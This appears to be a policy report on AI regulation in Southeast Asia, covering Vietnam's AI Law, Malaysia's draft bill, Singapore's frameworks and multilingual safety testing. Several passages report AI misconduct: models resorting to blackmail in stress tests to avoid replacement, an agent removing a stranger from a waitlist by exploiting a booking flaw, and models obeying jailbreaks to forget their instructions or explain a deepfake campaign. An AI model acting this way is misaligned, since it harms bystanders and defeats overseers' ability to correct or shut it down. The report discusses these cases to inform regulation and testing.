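Companies can test new systems in a sandbox, a supervised trial with lighter rules. Good results can count towards the conformity assessment or reduce other duties. Provincial governments or ministries approve trials in the first two tiers, depending on the trial's reach. Third-tier trials, which can include sensitive products, need approval from the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police.

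### Fines and compensation

An early draft would have allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's previous-year revenue for severe violations, or US$200 million for a company with revenue of US$10 billion, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*. The final law sets no amounts. Decree 401, the penalty decree for the digital technology industry, caps fines at VND 200 million, which is far less, and it may not cover breaches of the AI Law.

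Other sanctions could matter more than fines to a large company. Penalties in the draft of Decree 401 included suspending operations for up to 24 months and expelling foreign offenders, according to Index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. Serious violations of the AI Law can also lead to prosecution.

The law is stricter on compensation. If a high-risk system harms someone even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must pay. According to LuatVietnam's text, the deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have an agreement that allows it. A hospital that buys a surgical robot from abroad therefore needs to negotiate such a clause before using it.

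### General-purpose models

Vietnam's law sets no specific duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Decree 142 exempts a model from classification unless it is part of a particular system. The law mentions general-purpose models mainly as something the state wants to build, especially for Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages.

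Frontier developers still have duties for their own products. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a system and not just a model. The gap appears when a Vietnamese start-up builds a product on OpenAI's model. Viet An Law warns start-ups that connecting to such a model can change their product's risk level. The start-up has to classify the product and explain its risks, but the law does not require the foreign developer to give it the information it would need. Decree 142 eases the problem by requiring providers to supply only information that they can lawfully obtain and control, but as a result there may be no one who has to tell the ministry how the underlying model behaves.

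### A foreign image generator in Vietnam

Suppose an American company launched an image generator in September 2026, with a website in Vietnamese and subscriptions payable in dong.

1. **Scope.** The law very probably applies, because the company is selling an AI service to people in Vietnam. The answer would be less clear for an English-language site that merely did not turn Vietnamese users away.
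2. **Model and product.** The underlying model needs no classification of its own. The website does, since it is a system.
3. **High risk.** The generator does not match any of the listed systems that Tilleke & Gibbins describe, even if people could use it to make sexual deepfakes.
4. **Medium or low risk.** Its photorealistic pictures could make people believe that something really happened, so it is probably medium-risk. Decree 142 allows exceptions for some tools used in art, games and film, and the company might try to use one. That argument would be weak for a tool that makes convincing pictures of real people.
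5. **Before launch.** The company must prepare a classification file and notify the ministry. It must also build in the hidden marks that Article 11 requires. It needs no conformity assessment, official approval or legal contact point in Vietnam.
6. **If users start undressing women's photographs.** Those users break the law. If the abuse seriously infringes people's rights, it is also a serious incident, and the company must act and report it. The ministry can demand that the company suspend the generator.

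If the company ignored that demand, Vietnam would have to block the site, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. But the AI Law would give officials more options before that. They could run sample tests, ask the company how it manages risks and identify a specific duty it had broken.

### What Vietnam took from the EU

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The most obvious are the risk classes, the split between provider and deployer, and conformity assessment. Some of the Act's strongest parts are missing:

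| | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Named practices, such as social scoring | Harmful purposes, such as systematic deception |
| High-risk uses | Include recruitment, policing and migration | 46 listed systems in six sectors |
| General-purpose models | Documentation and copyright duties, plus safety duties for the most capable | No specific duties |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in the law |
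| Compensation | Left to other laws | Deployer pays for harm from high-risk systems, even without fault |

An earlier Vietnamese draft was closer to the European model. It included both a separate class of "unacceptable" systems and the revenue-based fines. The final law turned that class into the list of banned purposes.

Vietnam's law also includes industrial policy. It sets up a national AI development fund, promises start-ups vouchers for computing power and helps them pay for conformity assessments. Baker McKenzie noted that the 2025 draft offered direct support that the EU Act did not, perhaps to attract technology companies. This support also makes it harder for Vietnam to be strict, because the Ministry of Science and Technology must both promote and police the industry.

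### Malaysia's proposed bill

Malaysia's AI Governance Bill is still a draft and could change. The National AI Office, part of the Ministry of Digital, consulted the public on it from 10 to 31 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office closes consultation on AI Governance Bill including testing requirements* (2026). The bill would apply to systems that companies develop, sell or use in Malaysia. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) report that it would exempt personal or family use and systems used only for defence or security.

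The consultation paper also proposes three classes but defines them differently. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the top class, which the bill would ban, covers systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. High-risk systems create a risk of harm without such intent, and low-risk systems pose no foreseeable material harm.

Intent is a strange way to classify software, because the same image generator would be illegal if a blackmailer used it and high-risk if an advertising agency did. The high-risk class could also become very large, since almost any useful system creates some risk. The paper proposes weighing factors such as the likelihood of harm, which could narrow the class but would give companies less certainty than Vietnam's list. A general image generator would probably be medium-risk in Vietnam but could well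 be high-risk in Malaysia.

Malaysia's AI bill would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks, keep records, monitor the system and maintain human oversight. Wilson Ugak Kumbong, the deputy digital minister, told Parliament that the bill would create a statutory duty of care for those who develop and implement AI, according to The Sun's *Malaysia's AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). This duty would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, beyond following specific rules. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in February that the authorities could act against negligence if someone misused an AI system for fraud, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026).

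In November he told Parliament that both developers and deployers could be liable for harmful AI content, depending on their role and degree of control, according to *马来西亚拟加强AI陪伴类应用监管* (2026), a report on 中国侨网, a Chinese site for overseas Chinese. This would help in cases like the small "nudifying" app built on another company's model. The app's operator decides the product's purpose, the model's developer decides which images the model will refuse to make, and a court could hold each responsible for its own part.

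A new Central AI Authority would supervise assessments, investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risks. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), Gobind said incident reports under the bill would help the government spot patterns and improve safeguards. He also said existing sectoral channels would share the work, with the Health Ministry covering mental health.

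Malaysia's Online Safety Act does not currently cover stand-alone chatbots in practice. Under the proposals, developers of chatbots for children would have to carry out regular risk assessments and filter harmful content, according to The Star. The government is also worried about children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions and is considering compulsory crisis procedures, which would presumably require an app to direct a distressed child to help.

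### Systems that resist being switched off

On 28 October 2026 Gobind told Parliament that the government was aware of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding being shut down, "as Anthropic has reported" (translated from Malay), according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026). He connected the bill to this risk, which is seldom raised in the region's debates about deepfakes. His remark probably referred to experiments by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in which some models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios to avoid being replaced. These were stress tests, so they do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

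Human oversight and incident reports would help if such a system were already running in a Malaysian bank, but they would do less about the model's underlying tendencies, which its developer shapes abroad before release. The proposed classes sort systems by intent and likely harm and don't account for how capable a model is or how independently it can act. If the government wants the bill to address this risk, it could require developers to share the results of their own shutdown tests before selling a system for high-risk uses.

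Checking those results would take specialists. The government is setting up a Malaysia AI Safety Institute under AI Malaysia, a body led by the digital ministry. The institute would research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for different sectors. In November Gobind said it was still being developed.

### Indonesia's draft regulations

Indonesia has chosen to start with presidential regulations rather than a statute. In August 2025 Komdigi consulted the public on a white paper for a national AI roadmap. It has since worked on two draft regulations, one on AI ethics and the other on the roadmap for 2026–2029. The government aimed to issue them in 2025, then in early 2026, and missed both targets while companies lobbied over the drafts.

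President Prabowo does not appear to have signed either regulation, so both are apparently still drafts without legal force. The government plans to introduce a statute later.

If signed, the presidential regulation could assign work to ministries and lead them to write rules for their own sectors, but Indonesian law generally reserves criminal penalties for statutes and regional regulations. A company that ignored the ethics rules would probably face only the administrative measures that ministries can already use. These can include blocking access, as Indonesia did with Grok despite having no AI law.

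### Legislating now or waiting

The main argument for legislating early is that older laws mostly apply after harm has occurred. Gobind has described Malaysia's bill as a preventive layer on top of existing laws, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The Grok case supports this view, because the law on offensive messages that MCMC relied on did not clearly require safeguards in the product.

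Vietnam still had much work to do after passing its law. Eighteen of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government, and the list of high-risk systems came out four months after the law took effect. Companies whose systems predated the law had to submit a transition notice through the national portal by the end of June, but Tilleke & Gibbins reported on 5 June that the portal had not launched and that the ministry had announced no alternative.

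This probably left few people worse off, because most duties had not yet taken effect. The main test for inspectors will come in March 2027, when they have to deal with 46 kinds of high-risk system and many more medium-risk ones. Wealthier regulators have struggled too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

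Singapore's updated national AI strategy commits it to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". In July 2026, the MP Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would make regulation necessary, and whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions such as hiring (MDDI, 2026). Without thresholds set in advance, a government can keep postponing a law even as the harm grows.

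Malaysia's delays look less like a strategy. Gobind called the bill nearly complete in November 2025 (The Star, *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*, 2025), and in February 2026 he promised to introduce it that year. By October he expected to introduce it in early 2027 (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). The extra time is still useful if it lets the drafters learn from Vietnam's missing portal and address systems that resist shutdown.

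The number of people who can test a system and understand the results probably matters more than the date of the statute. Malaysia could have its safety institute test image generators before the bill passes. Such tests would have helped in January 2026, when governments had to decide whether to believe xAI's promises. Vietnam's ministry already has the power to run sample tests, and publishing the first results would show whether the law is working.

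## Voluntary frameworks and model testing

Singapore, which has no general AI law, has issued voluntary frameworks since 2019 and built up the tools and staff to test AI systems. Malaysia and Indonesia have shorter guidance.

### Why a government might choose guidance

Guidance changes quickly. IMDA issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

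A government may also not yet know what to require. Common ways of testing models fall far short of a robust safety assessment, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). If a law required models to pass such a test, companies could train their models to pass it without making the models much safer.

Singapore also has a commercial motive for voluntary rules. IMDA both promotes and regulates the digital economy, and Singapore wants AI companies to set up there. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Anthropic opened an office in the city in October 2026 and that the state investment fund GIC is one of its main backers. A small country that imposed costly duties on its own could lose such business. The same motive could keep rules voluntary for longer than is safe.

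The main weakness of guidance is that the worst offenders, such as the operators of "nudifying" apps, will ignore it. Singapore's government has suggested it will go beyond guidance. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared AI to civil aviation, which has thousands of standards and regulations, and wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, 2026). In October the government was considering stronger protections for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

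### The 2024 framework

The framework for generative AI has nine parts, which it calls dimensions. Most are written for several audiences at once. For the company that develops a model, they come to this:

| Dimension | What the model's developer should do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Settle in advance which risks it handles and which fall to cloud companies and deployers |
| Data | Control the quality of training data and follow personal data law |
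| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices, evaluate the model and disclose the results |
| Incident reporting | Let outsiders report weaknesses, fix them, and notify the authorities of serious incidents where the law requires it |
| Testing and assurance | Have independent testers check the model |
| Security | Design security in from the start and filter out malicious prompts |
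| Content provenance | Support watermarks and signed metadata |
| Safety and alignment research | Study how to keep models in line with human intentions, and look for dangerous abilities |
| AI for public good | Help governments find uses for AI, and develop energy-efficient technology |

The foundation proposes that responsibility depend on how much control each party has. A bank that builds a chatbot on a frontier developer's closed model can filter the chatbot's answers but cannot inspect the training data, so the developer should take responsibility for the data. If the bank uses an open model instead, it has more control and should at least download the model from a reputable site. Some developers, including Google and OpenAI, had already agreed to cover certain copyright claims against their customers. For harms that no one anticipated, the foundation suggests studying no-fault insurance.

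The most concrete proposal is a "food label" for models. A developer would publish an overview of its training data, computing infrastructure, test results and safety measures, along with the model's known risks, its intended use and how users' data is handled. This would help a Vietnamese start-up that has to classify a product built on a foreign model. In January 2026, a label for Grok would have given MCMC a list of claimed safeguards to check.

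To protect trade secrets, developers can decide how much detail to give. The foundation also leaves policymakers to define which models are risky enough to need more oversight.

### The 2026 framework for AI agents

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as reading a calendar and then making a booking. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, so it puts little direct pressure on frontier developers.

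Suppose a clinic wants an agent to manage appointments. Under the framework, the clinic would first limit what the agent can do, perhaps letting it add bookings but not delete them. It would name the people responsible for the agent and require a person's approval for any serious or irreversible action. It would test the agent, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. It would also tell staff and patients what the agent can do and which data it can see.

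IMDA also warns that people tend to trust a capable system too much and stop checking it, so organisations should regularly audit whether human approval still works. Vietnam faces the same problem with systems left off its high-risk list because a person reviews their decisions.

In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for testing agents, which covers their actions throughout a task as well as the final result. At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist (Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Testing only the final result would have missed this.

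### What could give guidance force

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company that ignored the guidance and then caused harm might find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

Government purchasing could put more pressure on developers. More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, use Anthropic's coding tool, Koh reported. Public contracts could require developers to provide the food-style label and independent tests. It is unconfirmed whether Singapore's contracts do so.

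Sector regulators can add pressure because companies depend on their licences. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. A bank has more reason to follow guidance from its own supervisor than a general framework from IMDA.

Singapore has also started to accredit AI testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, in October 2026. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It applies to the testing firm, so customers still have to read the test report to judge the AI product.

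Customers can demand such reports, and a hospital might well refuse to buy an untested chatbot. But customer demand protects buyers better than bystanders. If a stranger puts a woman's photograph into an image generator, she is not the company's customer, and the stranger may prefer a tool with no safeguards.

### Testing finished products

The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, maintains the AI Verify toolkit, which companies use to check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust. Its open-source tool for testing language models is called Project Moonshot. IMDA has also written a starter kit for testing chatbots and similar applications. The draft covered made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of data and vulnerability to attack, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*

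In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation began a pilot that paired 17 companies deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). The testers examined finished applications because a model's safety depends on where it is used. An error that hardly matters in a shop's chatbot could injure a patient in a clinic.

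The pilot found that testing still needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank took part, submitting a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their insurance. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that testers tried hostile prompts in several languages and scripts.

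### A safety test in ten languages

The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests the underlying models. It led an exercise with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*).

1. The team assembled 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were "jailbreaks", which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each.
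2. People and translation software put them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations.
3. The team ran the prompts on Google's Gemma 2 and on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download both models, so the testers did not need special access.
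4. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. Human reviewers then made their own judgement, which took precedence.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The team did not publish which model got which score, so customers cannot use the results to choose between the models. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

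One prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused in English but answered in Telugu, one with step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics. The AI judge accepted that answer because it mentioned ethics, a kind of mistake it made often. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers in such tests.

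In Malay, the models sometimes refused a request and then carried it out anyway. Jailbreaks that told them to forget their previous instructions were notably successful. Some answers switched to Indonesian, English or even Japanese. Translation also changed the test, because a prompt about forging handwriting became one about copying it, which sounds much less suspicious.

The study is a useful warning but a weak basis for ranking languages or models. It used one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study did not test Indonesian or Vietnamese, the national languages of the two most populous of the four states. It also covered only text, so it does not show whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph when prompted in Malay.

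### Malaysia and Indonesia

Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which the science ministry launched in September 2024, set out seven principles, including fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. The guidelines address users, policymakers, and developers and suppliers separately. They also describe consumer rights, such as being told when a company uses AI and asking to deal with a person instead, but do not make these rights enforceable.

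Indonesia's communications ministry issued Circular Letter 9 of 2023 that December to companies that program AI and to public and private operators of electronic systems. It lists nine ethical values, including inclusivity, security, transparency and respect for intellectual property, which organisations are supposed to use in their internal policies. The circular sets no penalties, but existing laws on personal data and online content still apply.

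Neither document is backed by a testing programme like Singapore's, so a company can endorse a principle such as fairness without anyone checking whether it follows that principle. Singapore's work has had more influence in the region, and ASEAN modelled its own AI guides on it.

### Do companies follow the frameworks?

The number of companies that follow the three countries' guidance is unconfirmed. The public evidence from Singapore is mainly about participation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI commented on the 2024 framework, and the revised agent framework includes case studies from Google and Tencent. Commenting on a framework does not commit a company to following it, and companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

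Studies of other voluntary commitments give some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about promises made in 2023, and the average score was a little over half. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covers much of what Singapore's food label would contain, gave developers an average of about 40 out of 100, with xAI scoring 14. Both studies measure disclosure, so companies may do more than they publish. But the food label requires disclosure, and companies' voluntary disclosure has been poor.

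Frontier developers know about Singapore's tests. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, cites the ten-language exercise in discussing how safety training can weaken outside English. It is unconfirmed whether any frontier developer has changed a model or a policy as a result.

Singapore has since signed testing agreements with Microsoft (June 2026) and Anthropic (October). The Anthropic agreement provides for technical exchanges on evaluating its models, but Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased ones, according to Koh. Without early access, the institute will mostly find problems after a model's release.

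The institute could check whether the exercise had an effect by running the same prompts on the latest models from Google and Mistral. It would also need some new prompts, because the originals are public and developers may have trained on them. If the models had improved more in Malay than in comparable languages outside the exercise, that would be some evidence that the developers had acted on the results.

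## ASEAN's regional guidance

ASEAN also adopted Singapore's voluntary approach. It published a guide to AI governance in 2024 and one on generative AI in January 2025, both voluntary. It has since announced a network on AI safety and signed a binding agreement on the digital economy, but it has no common rule on deepfakes.

### Why ASEAN issues guides

ASEAN's members can bind themselves by treaty only if they all agree on the text. The ASEAN Charter also commits them to non-interference in each other's internal affairs, and control over speech is among the most sensitive of these. A regional rule on false content, for example, could require the Philippines to take a position on what Vietnam's police ask Facebook to hide. If two members disagreed about such a rule, no ASEAN court or regulator could decide who was right. ASEAN has a dispute procedure for its economic agreements, but members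 have almost never used it.

A guide avoids these problems because a government can endorse it and ignore the parts it dislikes. It also suits countries with very different resources. *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a paper from ERIA, a Jakarta research institute that advises ASEAN, reports that only six member states have explicit AI strategies. After a January meeting in Hanoi, the digital ministers noted recommendations that drew on talks with industry in a joint statement (ASEAN, 2026). The organisers had designed these as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", so that each state could choose what fitted its priorities and readiness.

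### The 2024 guide

The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) covers commercial, non-military uses of what ASEAN calls traditional AI, meaning systems that predict, classify or recommend. It is written mainly for organisations that build or deploy such systems. Its seven principles are transparency, fairness, safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability and robustness.

ASEAN's guidance recommends assessing a system's risk and then choosing one of three levels of human involvement. At the highest level, a person makes the final decision, as a doctor might when software suggests a diagnosis. At the middle level, a person supervises the system and steps in when necessary. At the lowest level, the system acts without human involvement, as a shop's software could when recommending products.

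ASEAN at first only listed six risks of generative AI and recommended separate guidance and a working group with officials from every member state. It issued the guidance and formed the working group within a year.

### Who shaped the 2024 guide

In July 2023, while ASEAN was preparing the guide, Reuters reported that EU officials had held talks with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to persuade them to follow the EU's lead on rules for AI companies. That October, Reuters reported that a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide had gone to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The draft was voluntary and, unlike the EU's planned law, did not name any unacceptable uses of AI.

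Singapore led the drafting and consulted the other member states, ASEAN's partner governments and industry, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. The EU is one of those partners, so it probably had a formal way to give its views, as the companies did. ASEAN also drew on the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019.

A voluntary guide was the most likely outcome even without the companies' comments, since a binding agreement would have needed the consent of all ten countries that were then ASEAN members. The public record also does not show which passages changed after the companies commented, so the guide is weak evidence that they prevailed over the EU.

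### The 2025 guide on generative AI

ASEAN's *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) starts from the six risks in the earlier guide:

- convincing mistakes, such as wrong medical advice, and people's tendency to treat the software as human
- inaccurate answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation, fraud and other malicious uses
- infringement of copyright and other intellectual property
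- leaks of private or confidential information
- bias learned from training data

ASEAN then makes 14 proposals in nine policy areas, which have the same names and order as the nine parts of Singapore's 2024 framework. Singapore's framework is largely about what companies should do, whereas ASEAN addresses all 14 proposals to regional policymakers and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. ASEAN does give companies some advice in an introductory chapter on principles, such as to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI.

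| Policy area | What ASEAN could do | Who would use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Hold forums on how to share responsibility, perhaps leading to a voluntary framework | Developers, cloud companies, deployers and users |
| Data | Share datasets in regional languages; bring privacy and data rules closer together | Developers and data protection authorities |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines; agree what developers should disclose about their models | Developers and deployers |
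| Incident reporting | Agree what counts as an incident and how to record it | Deployers |
| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools | Developers, deployers, testers and regulators |
| Security | Share methods for finding weaknesses; exchange information on attacks; write guidelines on secure design | Cybersecurity authorities and AI companies |
| Content provenance | Share good practice; collect real examples of marking techniques | Governments, companies and the public |
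| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and national safety institutes together | Researchers and governments |
| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use; run training and publicity | Governments, workers and the public |

Most of these proposals would take years to affect a product, because ASEAN would first have to agree on the benchmark or guideline and then each government or company would have to adopt it.

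All the member states worked on the text and consulted experts from Accenture, a consulting firm that deploys generative AI for clients. One of the guide's four case studies describes Accenture's own responsible AI programme, and the estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region by 2038 comes from an Accenture report. The firm has relevant experience, but it also profits when more companies adopt AI. In its note on methods, ASEAN does not mention consulting any group that works with victims of deepfakes or fraud, which may help explain the weakest part of the guide.

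### Deepfakes, incidents and frontier risks

ASEAN uses "deepfake" for any realistic image, recording or video made with deep learning, even if it doesn't show a real person, which is why it mentions legitimate uses in marketing, education and historical reconstruction. The misuses it discusses are mainly impersonation, identity theft and disinformation, including attempts to undermine elections.

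Sexual deepfakes get far less attention. ASEAN explicitly mentions non-consensual deepfake pornography only once, as an example in the chapter on frontier and systemic risks. It describes these risks as not yet widespread in the region. This was a misjudgement, because the Singapore school cases came before the guide and did not require a highly advanced model.

ASEAN favours watermarks and signed metadata for showing where content came from. It warns that people can alter or remove them and that governments will therefore also need policies and enforcement, but it does not suggest what those policies should be. A regional collection of examples would help officials choose a technique, but it would not make platforms show the marks to viewers.

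ASEAN suggests adopting common definitions of incidents, drawing on OECD work, and matching the reporting burden to the severity of the harm. It sets no reporting deadline and names no authority to receive reports. Common definitions would still be useful. If Indonesia and Malaysia had recorded complaints about Grok in the same way, they could have compared their evidence before deciding whether to restore access.

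The frontier risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN reported a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control, and it recommended further study. That assessment dated quickly. By October 2026, Gobind, Malaysia's digital minister, was citing systems that resist shutdown in support of his AI bill. ASEAN said it should review its 2024 guide periodically, and the frontier chapter of the newer guide now needs such a review.

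### The working group

The Working Group on AI Governance, chaired by IMDA, has existed since March 2024 and has coordinated all of ASEAN's AI initiatives since January 2025. It writes regional frameworks, organises research and training, and advises senior digital officials. It cannot investigate companies or give them orders.

The group's industry partners include Microsoft and Google. In June 2025 the group met in Singapore alongside a Microsoft seminar on the AI economy, and in September it held a course for policymakers with Google and the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. Officials need to learn from the companies that build the products, especially in states with few specialists of their own. But if the companies also help run the training, officials may hear too little about the case for binding rules. The group could reduce this risk by giving independent researchers and victims'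 organisations a comparable role.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia promoted the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the Network one of its priority economic projects, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). National leaders adopted the founding declaration, published by ASEAN (2025), at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The Network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help states develop safeguards.

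**Members.** The declaration is in the name of all the member states. It is unconfirmed which national institutes or officials will do the work.

ASEAN's leaders left ministers to define the AI Safety Network's operating framework and a sustainable funding model, and Malaysia was to bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The ministers' January 2026 statement mentions neither a budget nor a funding model.

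In October 2025, Gobind said that the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat would open in Kuala Lumpur early the next year (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). On 17 January 2026, he said that the digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In their own statement, the ministers did not mention the location and referred only to a commitment to make the Network operational. It is unconfirmed whether the secretariat has opened.

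The Network therefore has political backing and a host city, but no confirmed staff or funding. Malaysia is still developing its own AI safety institute, so it may have to rely on Singapore's.

### The digital ministers and deepfakes

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, days after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The Philippines blocked it on the second day of the meeting. Neither the joint statement nor the *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) mentions Grok or deepfakes. Officials usually negotiate such texts well in advance, which may explain the omission, but the ministers could have added a paragraph.

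They did welcome regional guidelines on regulating digital platforms, which are also recommendations, and a guide to preventing scams. The scam guide focuses on calls and text messages, so it does little about deepfake investment advertisements on Facebook. In the declaration, they promised closer cooperation on AI safety through the working group and the Network.

ASEAN's information ministers deal with social media separately. In 2025 they were finalising guidelines on its safe and responsible use, according to The Sun's *Asean adopts KL declaration for safe social media use*. The digital ministers are due to meet next in Brunei in January 2027.

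### The digital economy agreement

On 14 November 2026, all 11 ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which, unlike the guides, is legally binding. It covers AI, payments, data flows and cybersecurity, and is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). ASEAN had not published the text by the day after the signing, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026, *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布*). It is unconfirmed whether the agreement mentions deepfakes or gives AI companies any duties.

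The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) may do little about deepfakes. When negotiations ended, ASEAN (2026) listed online safety among the subjects covered, but ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) had described the aim as protecting the parties to a digital transaction. Someone who loses money to a deepfake advertisement might count as a party, but a schoolgirl shown in a sexual deepfake would not. The AI clause in a similar agreement that Singapore signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020 only commits governments to try to promote ethical frameworks.

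The ASEAN agreement also lets members start particular projects when they are ready, and others can join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said this would stop the slowest member from setting the pace. Governments could use the same method for safety rules.

### Have the guides influenced national law?

Indonesia's circular on AI ethics dates from December 2023 and Singapore's first framework from 2019, so neither can have copied the finished ASEAN guides. Malaysia issued its national guidelines seven months after the first ASEAN guide, and both have seven principles. But similar principles appear in earlier OECD and UNESCO texts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Malaysia drew on the ASEAN guide.

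Vietnam's law includes binding versions of the guide's ideas on marks, labels and incident reports, but its basic structure comes from the EU. Malaysia's labelling duty for large platforms also fits ASEAN's advice. Singapore's ban on election deepfakes goes well beyond that advice, because ASEAN recommends transparency, while Singapore bans these deepfakes even if they are labelled.

Regional testing would be a better sign of ASEAN's influence, because a single state has less reason to do it alone. Singapore's ten-language safety test included Malay, but the test's government partners came from outside ASEAN. The guides may matter more in member states without an AI strategy, where officials could use them as a first draft. They have also had some use in diplomacy. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), for instance, cites both.

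### Joint rules after Grok

A commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued that the Grok blocks gave ASEAN an opportunity to develop practical regional principles on sexual deepfakes and other AI harms to women and children, instead of waiting for broad frameworks on Western models. ASEAN could build on its existing declaration on protecting children from online exploitation.

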